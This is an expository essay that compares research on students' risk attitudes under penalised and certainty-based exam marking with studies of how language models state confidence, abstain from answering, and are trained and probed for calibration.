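If value is linear, the slope is the same everywhere, so the last fraction is 1 and the best report is q = p. Economists call someone risk-averse if extra reward matters less to them the more they already have. With risk aversion, the fraction is below 1 for any report above one half, so the best report is below p. For reports below one half, the best report is above p, so risk aversion pulls every report towards 0.5. For a student whose value is the square root of the reward, the best report at p = 0.8 is about 0.74.

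Loss aversion works differently, because its effect depends on what the student counts as zero. If the reward is minus the Brier score, every imperfect report is a loss, and doubling all the losses doesn't change the best report. When training their model, Damani and colleagues gave one point for a right answer before subtracting the Brier score, which puts right answers above zero and wrong ones below it. Doubling the losses then halves the odds of the best report, so 0.8 becomes 0.67 and 0.5 becomes 0.33. Loss aversion therefore lowers reports both above and below 0.5.

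### When a student needs a gamble to pass

A pass mark makes the value of marks highly nonlinear, because all scores below it are worth the same and so are all scores above it. A student might have one question left, need three more marks to pass, and be 55% sure of the answer. The honest level is 1, but it can earn only one mark, so choosing it guarantees a fail. Level 3 gives a 55% chance of passing, and losing six marks for a wrong answer doesn't matter because the student would fail anyway. A second student, who is exactly on the pass mark and 95% sure of the last answer, has a reason to understate their confidence. Level 3 has a higher expected mark but a 5% chance of failing the exam, while level 1 carries no such risk.

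In *A test taker's gamble*, Romm, Schoer and Kika set up this situation with 102 first-year economics students in Johannesburg. The students took a ten-question test with three options per question, gaining two points for a right answer and losing one for a wrong one. After a solvable first question, all the options were wrong, so partial knowledge couldn't help and every answer was a guess with an expected value of zero. The researchers randomly assigned each student a starting score of 35, 47, 53 or 65 points. They paid one rand per point, plus a bonus of 50 rand to anyone who finished with 50 or more points.

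Students who started very low took more risks, and those who started with a borderline pass took fewer, which fits the incentives. Students with 53 points could secure the bonus, which required 50, by leaving the whole test blank. Those with 35 needed at least eight right answers out of ten, so answering was a poor gamble but their only chance at the bonus. Among students who started at 65, those in greater financial need, for whom each point presumably mattered more, played safe, while the others gambled. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had only about 25 students and the study used money in place of grades. The directions are what one would expect if students aim for the result they need rather than the best average mark.

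### Students who leave questions blank

Most research on risk in exams is about whether students answer at all. A blank shows that the student's confidence fell below some threshold, and researchers examine whether fear of losing marks raises that threshold.

The best-designed study linking students' risk attitudes to their exam answers is *Student Performance and Loss Aversion* (Karle, Engelmann and Peitz, 2020). It measured the loss aversion of 646 students in Germany about three months before an introductory economics exam. Each student was offered a series of coin tosses, with €4 to win and between €0.60 and €4 to lose. Students who refused to risk even €1.20 counted as strongly loss-averse, and those willing to risk €2.40 or more counted as weakly loss-averse or neutral. In the exam, a right answer earned three points, a blank answer earned one point, and a wrong answer earned none.

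The exam had no negative marks, but a student who thinks of the one point for a blank as already theirs will see answering as a chance to gain two points or lose one. Answering is then worthwhile only when p is above λ/(λ + 2). A student with λ = 1 should answer whenever they are more than one-third sure. The threshold rises to one half at λ = 2, and is above 62% for the strongly loss-averse group.

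Strongly loss-averse students answered about two fewer of the 29 valid questions than otherwise similar students in the least loss-averse group. They also gave about 1.5 fewer right answers and scored about three points lower out of 87. Aversion to risk without losses, which Karle and colleagues measured with a separate set of lotteries, did not predict who left questions blank.

One of their predictions had only weak support. If loss-averse students simply demand more certainty before answering, the answers they give should be right more often, but there was no clear sign of this across the whole class. Loss aversion may partly be a proxy for lower ability, which would reduce accuracy and cancel the effect. The expected pattern did appear among students outside business and economics. Business and economics students tended to answer nearly every question, so caution could have little visible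 effect on their results.

In *Hit or Miss?*, Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022) studied attitudes to risk on the Turkish university entrance exam. They had scores but no record of individual answers, so they worked backwards from the scores, using the fact that penalties combined with skipping make some totals much more common than others. Their model implies that attitudes to risk differ with gender and ability, and that women are more risk-averse. This evidence is valuable because the exam's stakes are very high, but the attitudes are inferred from a model of how candidates answer, not measured separately as they were in Germany.

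If people dislike losses in themselves, rewording a scoring rule should change their behaviour. At the University of the Balearic Islands, 537 students took midterm exams worth 20% to 33% of a course grade. Half read a conventional rule, such as five points for a right answer, none for a blank and 1.25 off for a wrong one. The other half were told that they started with 100 points and would lose five for each blank and 6.25 for each error. The two rules give identical scores. But under the second wording a blank is also a loss, so loss aversion no longer favours leaving a question blank, much as doubling every penalty did not change the incentives under the plain Brier score. Students who read the second version left 18–20% fewer questions blank.

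Their scores didn't improve, though, because they did slightly worse on the exam as a whole. Among the 166 students who later completed a survey of their preferences, risk aversion seemed to explain the effect and loss aversion did not, the reverse of the German result. The survey covered less than a third of the students, so the German measurements deserve more weight on this point.

A similar experiment at the University of Warsaw, reported in *To answer or not to answer?* (Krawczyk, 2012), found no effect. Half the students in an exam were given a rule with explicit penalty points, and the other half a version without them. Loss aversion predicts that the first group would answer fewer questions, but the two groups behaved alike. Removing the word "penalty" may be too slight a change, since students still know how a wrong answer affects their score, whereas the Balearic rewording also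 turned blanks into losses.

Caution can change behaviour without lowering marks. Perrone and Funk (2016, *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*) randomly varied which questions carried a penalty for wrong answers in a Spanish microeconomics exam with more than 500 students. Women did better than men on both parts of the exam, and their lead was larger on the part with penalties. Risk aversion affected which questions students answered but not their overall scores. In the German exam, by contrast, women answered about three fewer questions than men and gave about 3.5 fewer right answers. Differences in loss aversion explained roughly a quarter of the gap in questions answered.

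Karle and colleagues suggest how both results could be true. In some exams, students underestimate how hard the questions are. Their reluctance to answer then offsets their overconfidence, so cautious students end up closer to the best policy than bold ones. Together, these opposite errors can look like good judgement, which also makes it harder to infer a model's attitude to risk from its answers.

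### Students who state how sure they are

Under certainty-based marking, a student always answers and shows caution by choosing a lower certainty level. The most direct evidence comes from UCL, where Gardner-Medwin compared 331 students' voluntary coursework, averaging about 1,000 true/false questions each, with their 500-question end-of-year exams. Under the same marking scheme, the students used level 3 more cautiously in the exams, and the difference between coursework and exams was statistically clear at all three levels. Men and women did not differ significantly in either setting, and the relation between certainty-based scores and the number of right answers was almost identical across ethnic groups.

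Raising the stakes does not change the expected marks, so a student who cared only about expected marks would have had no reason to become more cautious. If revision made the students more accurate and they knew it, they should have ticked level 3 more often.

Students in UCL's exams were also more often too cautious than too confident. Across 17 exams, Gardner-Medwin calculated how much a student would have gained if the marks at each confidence level had been those of the best level for that student's accuracy. The correction exceeded 2% on 18% of papers where the student had been too cautious, and on 3.1% where the student had been too confident. The students had a lot of practice. Loss aversion would produce this imbalance, but nobody measured the students' attitudes to loss, and some of them may just have underrated what they knew.

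Newcomers seem to pay less attention to the exact penalties. For a medical admissions practice test with mostly multiple-choice questions, Gardner-Medwin's website used UCL's gentler scheme, under which users score best by switching to "medium" confidence at 50% and to "high" at 75%. In more than 10,000 answers, relatively inexperienced users behaved more as if they faced the usual penalties, for which the best switching points are 67% and 80%. They were too cautious for the gentler scheme, perhaps because they had a general sense of what "medium" and "high" should mean and had not yet received enough feedback to change it.

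Other examiners have long worried about the heavy penalty at level 3. Rashidi, Rezaei and Meysamie (2025), in *Comparison of Certainty-Based Marking (CBM) and Number Right Scoring (NRS)*, tried certainty-based marking with 935 medical students in Tehran. They object that Gardner-Medwin's scheme takes more marks for a confident error than it gives for a confident right answer, which they believe leads students to avoid the top level. They didn't measure attitudes to risk, so their results can't confirm this effect. In their survey, 67% of respondents favoured no penalty for high-certainty errors.

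Yet the heavy penalty makes the scheme proper. A penalty light enough for the most anxious students would give everyone else a reason to exaggerate their confidence. Suppose an examiner kept the other marks and cut the top penalty from −6 to −3. Level 3 would then be worth 6p − 3, which is more than level 2 whenever p is above one half. Nobody would have reason to use level 2, and students would jump from level 1 to level 3 at 60%.

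Economists thought they could solve this problem by rewarding people with chances of winning a prize. Under the binarized scoring rule, a participant reports a probability q that an event will happen. They then have a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning a fixed prize if it happens and a 1 − q² chance if it doesn't. The participant either wins or doesn't, so the curvature of their utility for money makes no difference. Anyone who prefers a higher chance of the prize to a lower one should report honestly, however risk-averse they are.

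Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the rule on students in Pittsburgh. A computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the researchers told participants the exact probability that it was red. Participants had the best chance of winning $8 if they reported that number back, and the researchers told everyone that accurate reports gave the best chance. The versions of the experiment differed in what else participants learned about the payments.

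| What participants saw | False reports, all probabilities | False reports when the probability was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Showing people the incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports. Where the true probability was not 50%, more than half of the false reports in the first version fell between the truth and 50%. Danz and colleagues also measured their participants' attitudes to risk, and these did not predict who misreported or in which direction. Earlier researchers had taken such a pull toward 50% as a sign of risk aversion, which does produce it under the ordinary Brier score.

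Participants probably gave false reports for two reasons. First, a false report costs very little. Someone who knows the chance is 80% and reports 70% has an 83% chance of winning instead of 84%, a loss worth eight cents. Second, the display shows the chance of winning for each urn separately. Moving from 80% to 70% takes five percentage points off that chance if the urn is red and adds 15 if it is blue, which looks worthwhile to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely. One participant, who described themselves as risk-averse, mostly stuck near 50% because it gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up, though truthfully reporting 80% would give an overall chance of 84%. The calculator, which combined the two chances, removed the pull toward 50% but left many false reports.

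In another version, participants saw no figures in advance but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had earned. As they gained experience, false reports rose from 21.7% at the start to 34.2% in the last two rounds. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, a later review by the same researchers (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs have incentives that discourage truthful reports in practice.

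This is hard to reconcile with Gardner-Medwin's advice that students should know exactly what each level earns. He criticises a five-level scheme that teachers sometimes use without telling students the marks, and argues that people judge well when they can see clear risks and outcomes. Two differences between the settings favour his view for exams: three levels are easier to grasp than a hundred possible reports, and a student who avoids level 3 at 85% loses a quarter of a mark on average, which adds up over 300 questions. Still, the Pittsburgh experiment shows that people can misreport under a rule that is proper for every attitude to risk, so cautious reporting is weak evidence of a dislike of risk.

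### Risk in the training objective

In its standard form, reinforcement learning maximises average reward. A reward of −6 counts exactly twice as much as one of −3 and cancels two rewards of +3. No term in the calculation makes a loss weigh more than a gain, and there is no pass mark, since the training program adds up the rewards for each output whatever the earlier ones earned. In this respect a model in training is closer than any student to the candidate whom the scoring rule assumes. (The division by the group's spread in GRPO also biases reports, but that comes from the update rule and has nothing to do with an aversion to loss.)

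But developers can change the objective, and some changes amount to giving the model a risk attitude. The table shows the best report under each of four objectives, again using the reward that gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score. The results hold if a model's attempts at a question are right or wrong independently and it states the same confidence each time.

| What training maximises | Best report when p = 0.8 | Best report when p = 0.3 |
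|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Average reward, with negative rewards doubled | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Best reward out of four attempts | 1.00 (rounded) | 0.76 |
| Average of the worst half of rewards | 0.60 | 0 |

The third row applies when a developer plans to sample several outputs and keep only the best. Under this reward, a right answer always scores at least as high as a wrong one, so the best of k attempts is wrong only if all k are wrong. The best report is therefore the chance that at least one attempt is right, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With four attempts, a model with a 30% chance on each would learn to state 0.76. That figure is correct for the batch but much too high for any single answer, which is what a user sees. The model is like a student who needs a gamble to pass, because in both cases the bad outcomes no longer count.

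The last row shows a risk-sensitive objective, the kind a developer might choose to prevent rare disasters. At p = 0.8, the worst half of the results consists of all the wrong answers (20% of the total) and some of the right ones (30% of the total). Within that half, 60% of the answers are right, so the best report is 0.6. At p = 0.3, the worst half contains only wrong answers, so the best report is 0.

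Limiting extreme rewards can have a similar effect. If a developer trained a model on Gardner-Medwin's marks but limited every reward to between −3 and 3 to keep training stable, the −6 would become −3. As with the gentler exam, level 2 would never have the highest expected reward, so the model should learn to jump from level 1 to level 3 at 60% confidence.

These distortions are easier to correct in a model than in a class of students. If training doubles all negative rewards and the model learns the best report, every stated confidence has half the odds it should have. Anyone who knows this can correct the confidences by doubling their odds, and the ranking of the answers stays the same throughout. Students differ in how much they dislike losing marks, so no single correction works for a whole class, and a more fearful student scores lower than an equally knowledgeable one who is less fearful.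 The correction fails when different chances of being right lead to the same report. For example, the 0 in the last row could mean a 30% chance or a 10% chance.

### Penalties stated in a prompt

A model could still acquire a risk attitude from its training text. Kalai and colleagues describe a first stage of training in which a model learns the distribution of language in a large body of writing. That writing includes the words of nervous students and gamblers, and advice never to leave a question blank. A model that imitates it may hesitate to answer when the penalty is six marks because people do, even if its later training was neutral about risk. It may also imitate different people in different contexts, and then it would have no single risk attitude to measure.

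Later training probably pushes the other way. Kalai and colleagues observe that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, from hard experience. Models mostly face right-or-wrong tests, where an error scores no lower than a blank. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L, someone who weights losses by λ should answer when p is above λL/(1 + λL). Right-or-wrong tests are equivalent to setting λ to zero, so the threshold is zero and any guess that might be right is worth making.

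"Why Language Models Hallucinate" includes examples of prompts that ask for an answer only if the model knows it. Asked for Adam Kalai's birthday on that condition, DeepSeek-V3, an open model, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Asked in the same way how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. These examples are hand-picked and date from May 2025, and "if you know" doesn't specify a penalty for a wrong answer. But a student with a strong dislike of being wrong would have left at least the birthday blank.

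Models do adjust their behaviour when a prompt states the scoring rule. Tests that Kalai and colleagues later published in *Nature* allow a rough estimate of the penalty for wrong answers that would suit a model's default behaviour. When the prompt gave credit only for right answers, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more of every hundred SimpleQA questions than it did by default and got about six more right, so roughly 9% of the extra answers were correct. Of the questions it answered by default, it got about 43% right. If each set of questions is treated as a whole, skipping the extra questions makes sense for any penalty above about 0.1 points, and answering the default ones makes sense for any penalty below about 0.77. By default, then, the model behaved like a candidate facing a light penalty, smaller than the one point earned for a right answer.

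The models did not become cautious enough under heavier penalties. All four leading models that faced penalties of 3 and 9 scored below zero. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers given were right. A loss-averse candidate with an accurate sense of p would have set a threshold for answering above 90% and scored well above zero. The models erred in the opposite direction from the cautious students at UCL.

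These models may be overconfident rather than risk-seeking. A loss-averse model that gives 97% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time would also answer too often and score below zero. Overconfidence may therefore be hiding caution in models, the reverse of Karle and colleagues' explanation for the Spanish exam, where caution may have hidden overconfidence. We can't tell risk-seeking from overconfidence using the scores alone, because they show which questions a model answered but not the probability it assigned to each answer being right.

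Separating a model's risk attitude from its confidence would take two measurements on the same questions. A researcher could first ask the model for its confidence with nothing at stake, then state a penalty for wrong answers and find the confidence at which the model switches from abstaining to answering. If it switches at 0.6 under a penalty of 3, the odds at the switch are 1.5, whereas a candidate who valued marks linearly would switch at odds of 3. This implies that λ, the weight the model gives lost marks relative to gained ones, is one half. Repeating the test at penalties of 1 and 9 would show whether λ is a stable trait or an artefact of the penalty stated in the prompt.

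The wording of the scoring rule also needs to be varied. The Balearic students answered more when the rule described blanks as losses, and the Warsaw students ignored a change of wording, so a model's response to one phrasing does not reliably predict its response to another. The two Balearic rules would work as prompts. A model that values marks linearly should abstain on the same questions whether it starts from zero or from full marks, while a model that has absorbed human loss aversion should answer more when it starts from full marks.

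A prompt can also state a confidence target instead of a penalty, such as "answer only if you are more than 75% sure." For someone who values marks linearly, this is equivalent to a penalty of 3. For anyone else the two differ, because risk attitude affects how they weigh a penalty but isn't needed to follow a target. If a model abstains correctly under the target but answers too often under the penalty, it is mishandling the penalty. If it answers too often under both, it probably overrates its chances. The Pittsburgh experiment gives some reason to expect the target to work better, since people who were told only that accuracy would be rewarded reported more truthfully than people who saw the payoff figures.

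All of these tests compare a model's choice with its stated confidence. If that confidence is inflated, or shifts when a prompt mentions a penalty, the λ calculated from it will be wrong.

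## Does a model's stated confidence reflect its internal uncertainty?

Examiners can't observe how sure a student is, so they have to trust the confidence level the student ticks. With a model, researchers can read the probabilities and activations (the numbers a network computes between its input and its output) behind an answer. In many of the models they have examined, these internal measures separate right answers from wrong ones better than the stated confidence does.

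### Three senses of an honest report

So far, an honest report has meant one that matches the chance of being right (q = p). Studies of what happens inside models also use two other senses: the report matches an internal confidence signal, whether or not that signal is accurate, or it matches what the model does next, such as submitting or withholding an answer.

Suppose a model gets 60% of questions about minor battles right, but when it answers any one of them many times, 95% of its answers agree. When a prompt tells it to withhold answers with less than an 80% chance of being right, it withholds its answers to these questions. The model then can't state a single confidence that honestly reflects its accuracy, the agreement among its answers, and its decision to withhold them.

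| Stated confidence | Matches the success rate (60%)? | Matches the internal signal (95%)? | Matches the action (withholding below 80%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.95 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.30 | No | No | Yes |

A proper scoring rule rewards a model only for stating confidence that matches how often it is right. *Position* (2026) notes that a model cannot check this kind of honesty by itself, because it needs an outside source of right answers. The model could in principle check whether its stated confidence matches its internal uncertainty by comparing its own samples.

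Researchers call the second sense faithfulness, and they often study it in a model's wording. A common measure is 1 minus the average gap between how decisive a statement sounds and how consistently the model makes it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a version that gives every level of internal confidence equal weight, so that wording unrelated to confidence scores 0.5. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with a perfect score could still make many errors, because firmly asserting a falsehood counts as faithful if the model repeats it consistently.

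### Measuring internal confidence

The simplest signal is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, which on a multiple-choice question is the probability of the chosen letter. The raw probabilities are usually too extreme, so researchers rescale them using other questions with known answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found discrimination of 0.62 to 0.80 for these rescaled probabilities and 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence in four models that answered without writing out their reasoning. The method works less well for models that reason at length first, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model writes it. The answer's probability is then close to 1, however doubtful the reasoning was.

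Another signal is agreement across samples, where the model answers the same question several times and the share of matching answers serves as its confidence. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it can miss errors that the model makes consistently. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared two recent models' answers to 99 trivia questions with three extra samples each. All three samples repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. Agreement had discrimination of 0.77 and 0.79, while stated confidence reached 0.96 and 0.94. These figures are rough because there were so few errors, but they show that an internal signal isn't always better than a stated one.

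The third method is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict from a model's activations whether its answer is right. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on 10,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. Its input was the activations of Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, just after the model finished reasoning and before it gave its answer. They then tested it on new trivia questions and on three other sets of factual questions.

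| Question set | Accuracy | Calibration error of stated confidence | Calibration error of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The comparison slightly favors the probe, because it was trained on an answer key and the model's stated confidence was not. Still, the probe could only use information already in the activations, and that information was enough for a good estimate even on question sets the probe was not trained on.

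Most of this information is about the question rather than the particular answer. When Qwen3-14B gave both correct and incorrect answers over several attempts at the same question, the probe's discrimination between them was only 0.65. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as choosing the most common answer. The probe can therefore estimate how often the model will be right about minor battles, but it is little help in choosing between two answers about the same battle.

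### When the stated number forms

Finding information in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. In steering, they add a vector to the activations, such as the average difference between activations in high-confidence and low-confidence cases.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used such interventions to test whether a model works out its stated confidence only when a prompt asks for it, or assesses the answer as it finishes writing and retrieves that assessment later. In their main experiments, Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions and rated its confidence in each answer. Steering the activations at the line break straight after the answer raised or lowered the rating, but steering one position later or just before the answer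 began did not. When they copied the activations at that line break from a question with a low rating to one with a high rating, the high rating fell, even though the question and answer it belonged to had not changed.

Those results favour the second account, in which the assessment exists before the model processes the request for a rating. The assessment also reflects more than the answer's probability. Together, six measures based on token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations after the answer explained 38%. The researchers found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some differences, in a reasoning model.

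### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave 1,000 factual questions with four options each to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They recorded the models' calibrated token probabilities and stated confidence, then asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. The two measures had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence was the worse guide to whether an answer was right, but each measure helped predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers accounted for the other.

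Steering showed that internal confidence causally affects whether Gemma abstains. As the researchers pushed the model's activations from low to high confidence, its abstention rate fell from 66.5% to 7.0%. Steering produced most of this effect by shifting probability from the option to abstain towards the real answers.

Kumaran's later study, which compared discrimination in four models, tested whether stated confidence is more informative about a model's coming decision to commit or abstain than about its answer. Its design comes from experiments in which a rat chooses left or right according to a smell, then either waits for a possible reward or gives up and starts again. The models first answered a question and rated their confidence, in response to prompts that didn't mention abstaining. A later prompt showed them their answer and let them either commit to it, so that a fictitious user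 would see it, or replace it with "I don't know".

Across eight models, including four reasoning models, stated confidence predicted whether a model would commit to its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with discrimination 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities did not reliably predict one better than the other. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted whether the model would later commit with a discrimination of 0.94, before any prompt had offered that choice. A probe for correctness at the same position reached 0.66.

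This gap could arise even if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model commits whenever that estimate is high enough, the estimate will predict its decisions better than it predicts the truth. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the four models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted commitment (a median of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects a readiness to commit that is partly independent of evidence about the answer.

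The test doesn't fully rule out the simpler explanation that the model forms one mistaken estimate of its chance of being right and uses it for both the rating and the decision. The mistake would then predict the decision but not whether the answer is right, which is the pattern Kumaran found. A student who wrongly thought they were good at anatomy would show the same pattern, ticking level 3 on anatomy questions and standing by the answers. Under either explanation, stated confidence is closer to honesty in the third sense than in the first, and a user who reads 0.9 as a 90% chance of a right answer will be misled.

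Even the third sense has limits. When a prompt told GPT-4o to abstain below a given level of confidence, it abstained far more often than instructed. With a threshold of only 46%, it still abstained about half the time when its calibrated confidence was 80%. GPT-4o may have abstained more because, in this test, abstaining meant asking an all-knowing model for help.

### Separate directions and circuits

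A model's stated confidence often fails to reflect the information it has about likely errors. One proposed explanation is that the model stores this information separately from the confidence it will state. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to predict how often Qwen2.5-7B would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe defines a direction in the model's activation space. The cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

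That number alone is weak evidence, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular. In a stronger test, Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. A probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its predictive power afterwards, so stated confidence seems to depend little on those directions. They then used the accuracy probe to set how far to steer the stated confidence on each question, which reduced Mistral-7B's expected calibration error on mathematics problems from 0.351 to 0.033. They describe miscalibration as a failure to read out knowledge that the model already has.

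Part of the separation may come from the experiment's design. Miao and Ungar took the activations for accuracy from a prompt for a solution, and those for stated confidence from a prompt for a rating without a solution. When they used one prompt for both, the directions for confidence and accuracy became opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. They attribute this to interference from reasoning, but their published prompt requests the rating first, so the model had not yet written any reasoning. The models were also small. In the larger Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran found a similarity of about 0.80 between the directions for stated confidence and token probability in the layers that best predicted abstention, and in Gemma 4 31B it was 0.35 to 0.48. Token probability is not the same as accuracy, but these figures make it unlikely that stated confidence is unrelated to other internal signals in every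 model.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that raise a model's stated confidence. They took questions that two models with about 3 billion parameters had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced each wrong answer in the conversation with the right one, and asked for a rating again. In some cases the rating fell sharply, meaning the model had been more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one. They used these cases to trace which connections raised the rating, and found a circuit with fewer than 0.6% of the possible connections, mostly in the middle and later layers. Cutting this circuit removed 74–79% of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones on those questions.

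Steering ten components of this circuit reduced calibration error on one set of factual questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama-3.2-3B. But Llama's Brier score was best (0.146) under milder steering that left a calibration error of 0.06, and it worsened to 0.161 at the setting with the lowest calibration error. This suggests that the stronger steering made the reports more alike, as with Ann, whose reports were perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors.

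### Numbers, words and the wording of the request

A model's stated confidence also depends on the response format. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles about an object hidden in one of three boxes. The clues in some puzzles ruled out two boxes, so the answer was certain, while the clues in others ruled out only one, so the model should have expressed doubt. On these uncertain puzzles, the model expressed certainty 14% of the time when it completed a sentence with a word such as "is" or "might", 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5.

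The researchers found 20 internal features that made the model express doubt and amplified them on the puzzles where it had been wrongly certain. This corrected 32 of 34 errors in the first format and 30 of 82 in the second, but only 1 of 241 in the third. Amplifying the same features could therefore change the confidence the model expressed in words while barely changing its numerical confidence. The result comes from one small model with its reasoning switched off, but it is a concern for confidence-based rewards, which usually score numbers.

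*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) observes that models' stated confidence also collapses in practice to a handful of values. It proposes reading confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens instead, which gives a continuous scale and lets training adjust the confidence directly. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes an extreme case. Probes could detect that a model was reasoning from corrupted input, but its stated confidence was little more than a yes-or-no check on whether the output looked plausible.

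Small changes to the request can also change a model's stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for confidence again in equivalent ways, such as asking for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracting it from one. The average change was between 0.04 and 0.08, and confidence crossed 0.8 for 4–9% of the answers. If 0.8 were the threshold for expert review, the wording of the request would decide whether an expert saw those answers.

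*MetaFaith* (2025) found that asking models to express uncertainty made their wording more faithful, but that the exact phrasing of the request mattered little. This can be reconciled with the earlier finding because *MetaFaith* compared average scores over whole datasets, and an average can stay the same when some answers rise above a threshold and others fall below it. An instruction's wording can also determine whether a model follows it at all. In their abstention experiments, Kumaran and colleagues found that the threshold instruction written for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B. They then generated 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them led Gemma to abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

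### What training changes

Damani and colleagues showed that adding a Brier term to the reward can greatly improve calibration, but the result leaves open what the model has learned. Training might connect the stated number to a signal the model already had, or it might teach the model a separate way to predict success, for example by associating obscure topics with low numbers. Both would make reports more honest in the first sense, and a proper scoring rule rewards them equally.

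Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, examined what training changed inside a model. Their reward for a stated confidence q was 2q − q² if the answer was right and −q² if it was wrong, which is algebraically the same as Damani and colleagues' reward. Calibration error on factual questions fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly. Training changed the probabilities of the model's words mainly at the confidence digit and hardly at all in the reasoning before it. A measure of similarity between the activations before and after training was close to 1 in every layer. Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a structure the model already had.

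Their evidence fits that account but doesn't establish it. The similarity measure compares the overall arrangement of the activations, which a new predictor might barely change if it used only a few directions. One would also expect a change at the confidence digit under either account, since the model writes the number there.

An experiment by Xi and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. They took reasoning that Qwen3-14B had written, replaced its stated confidence with the probe's score, and trained a model of the same family on the result. For comparison, they trained another copy of that model with the stated confidence set instead to the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers to the question that were correct. These percentages estimated accuracy better than the probe's scores did, but the model trained on them was less well calibrated. Xi and colleagues argue that a model can learn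 to state what its activations already encode, but can only memorise a difference between questions if its activations don't encode it. This supports the idea that training connects words to an existing signal, at least when it uses examples instead of rewards.

The training examples also have to include low confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered a plan for training Gemma 3 4B to report its confidence. Before training, the model gave nearly every answer close to the maximum confidence, and its discrimination was 0.55. Probes on its activations reached up to 0.84, so the activations held a signal that training could connect to stated confidence. Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and set a target confidence based on how many answers were correct. To avoid teaching the model falsehoods, the plan kept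 only the questions where the most common answer was correct. After training, discrimination fell to 0.51 and accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points, which met the plan's criteria for stopping.

The filter had removed almost all the low targets, so a model could fit the remaining examples well by always stating 95%. Cacioli then departed from the plan and trained on all 2,000 questions. Discrimination on new trivia questions rose to 0.77, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.50. But in practice the new model used only two numbers. Answers at 95% were right 77% of the time and answers at 5% were right 22% of the time, so the model had learned to sort answers into two groups, but its stated confidence did not match its accuracy. Accuracy fell about as much as it had with the filtered data, so the wrong answers in the new training data were probably not the main cause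 of the drop.

Cacioli describes the method as distilling self-consistency, but the targets were based on how many answers were correct, not how many matched. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, its target was 5%, whereas agreement alone would have produced a very high target. Much of the information in the targets therefore came from an answer key. The improvement doesn't show that the model learned to report an internal sense of how consistent its answers are, because it might have learned which kinds of trivia it gets wrong.

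To test this directly, a researcher could show a model, after training, one of its right answers and one of its wrong answers to the same question and ask for its confidence in each. If the model relies only on how hard the question looks, the two ratings will be nearly the same. The researcher could also use steering to raise or lower an internal signal. If training has connected the model's stated confidence to that signal, steering should change the stated confidence more than it did before training.

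### How students compare

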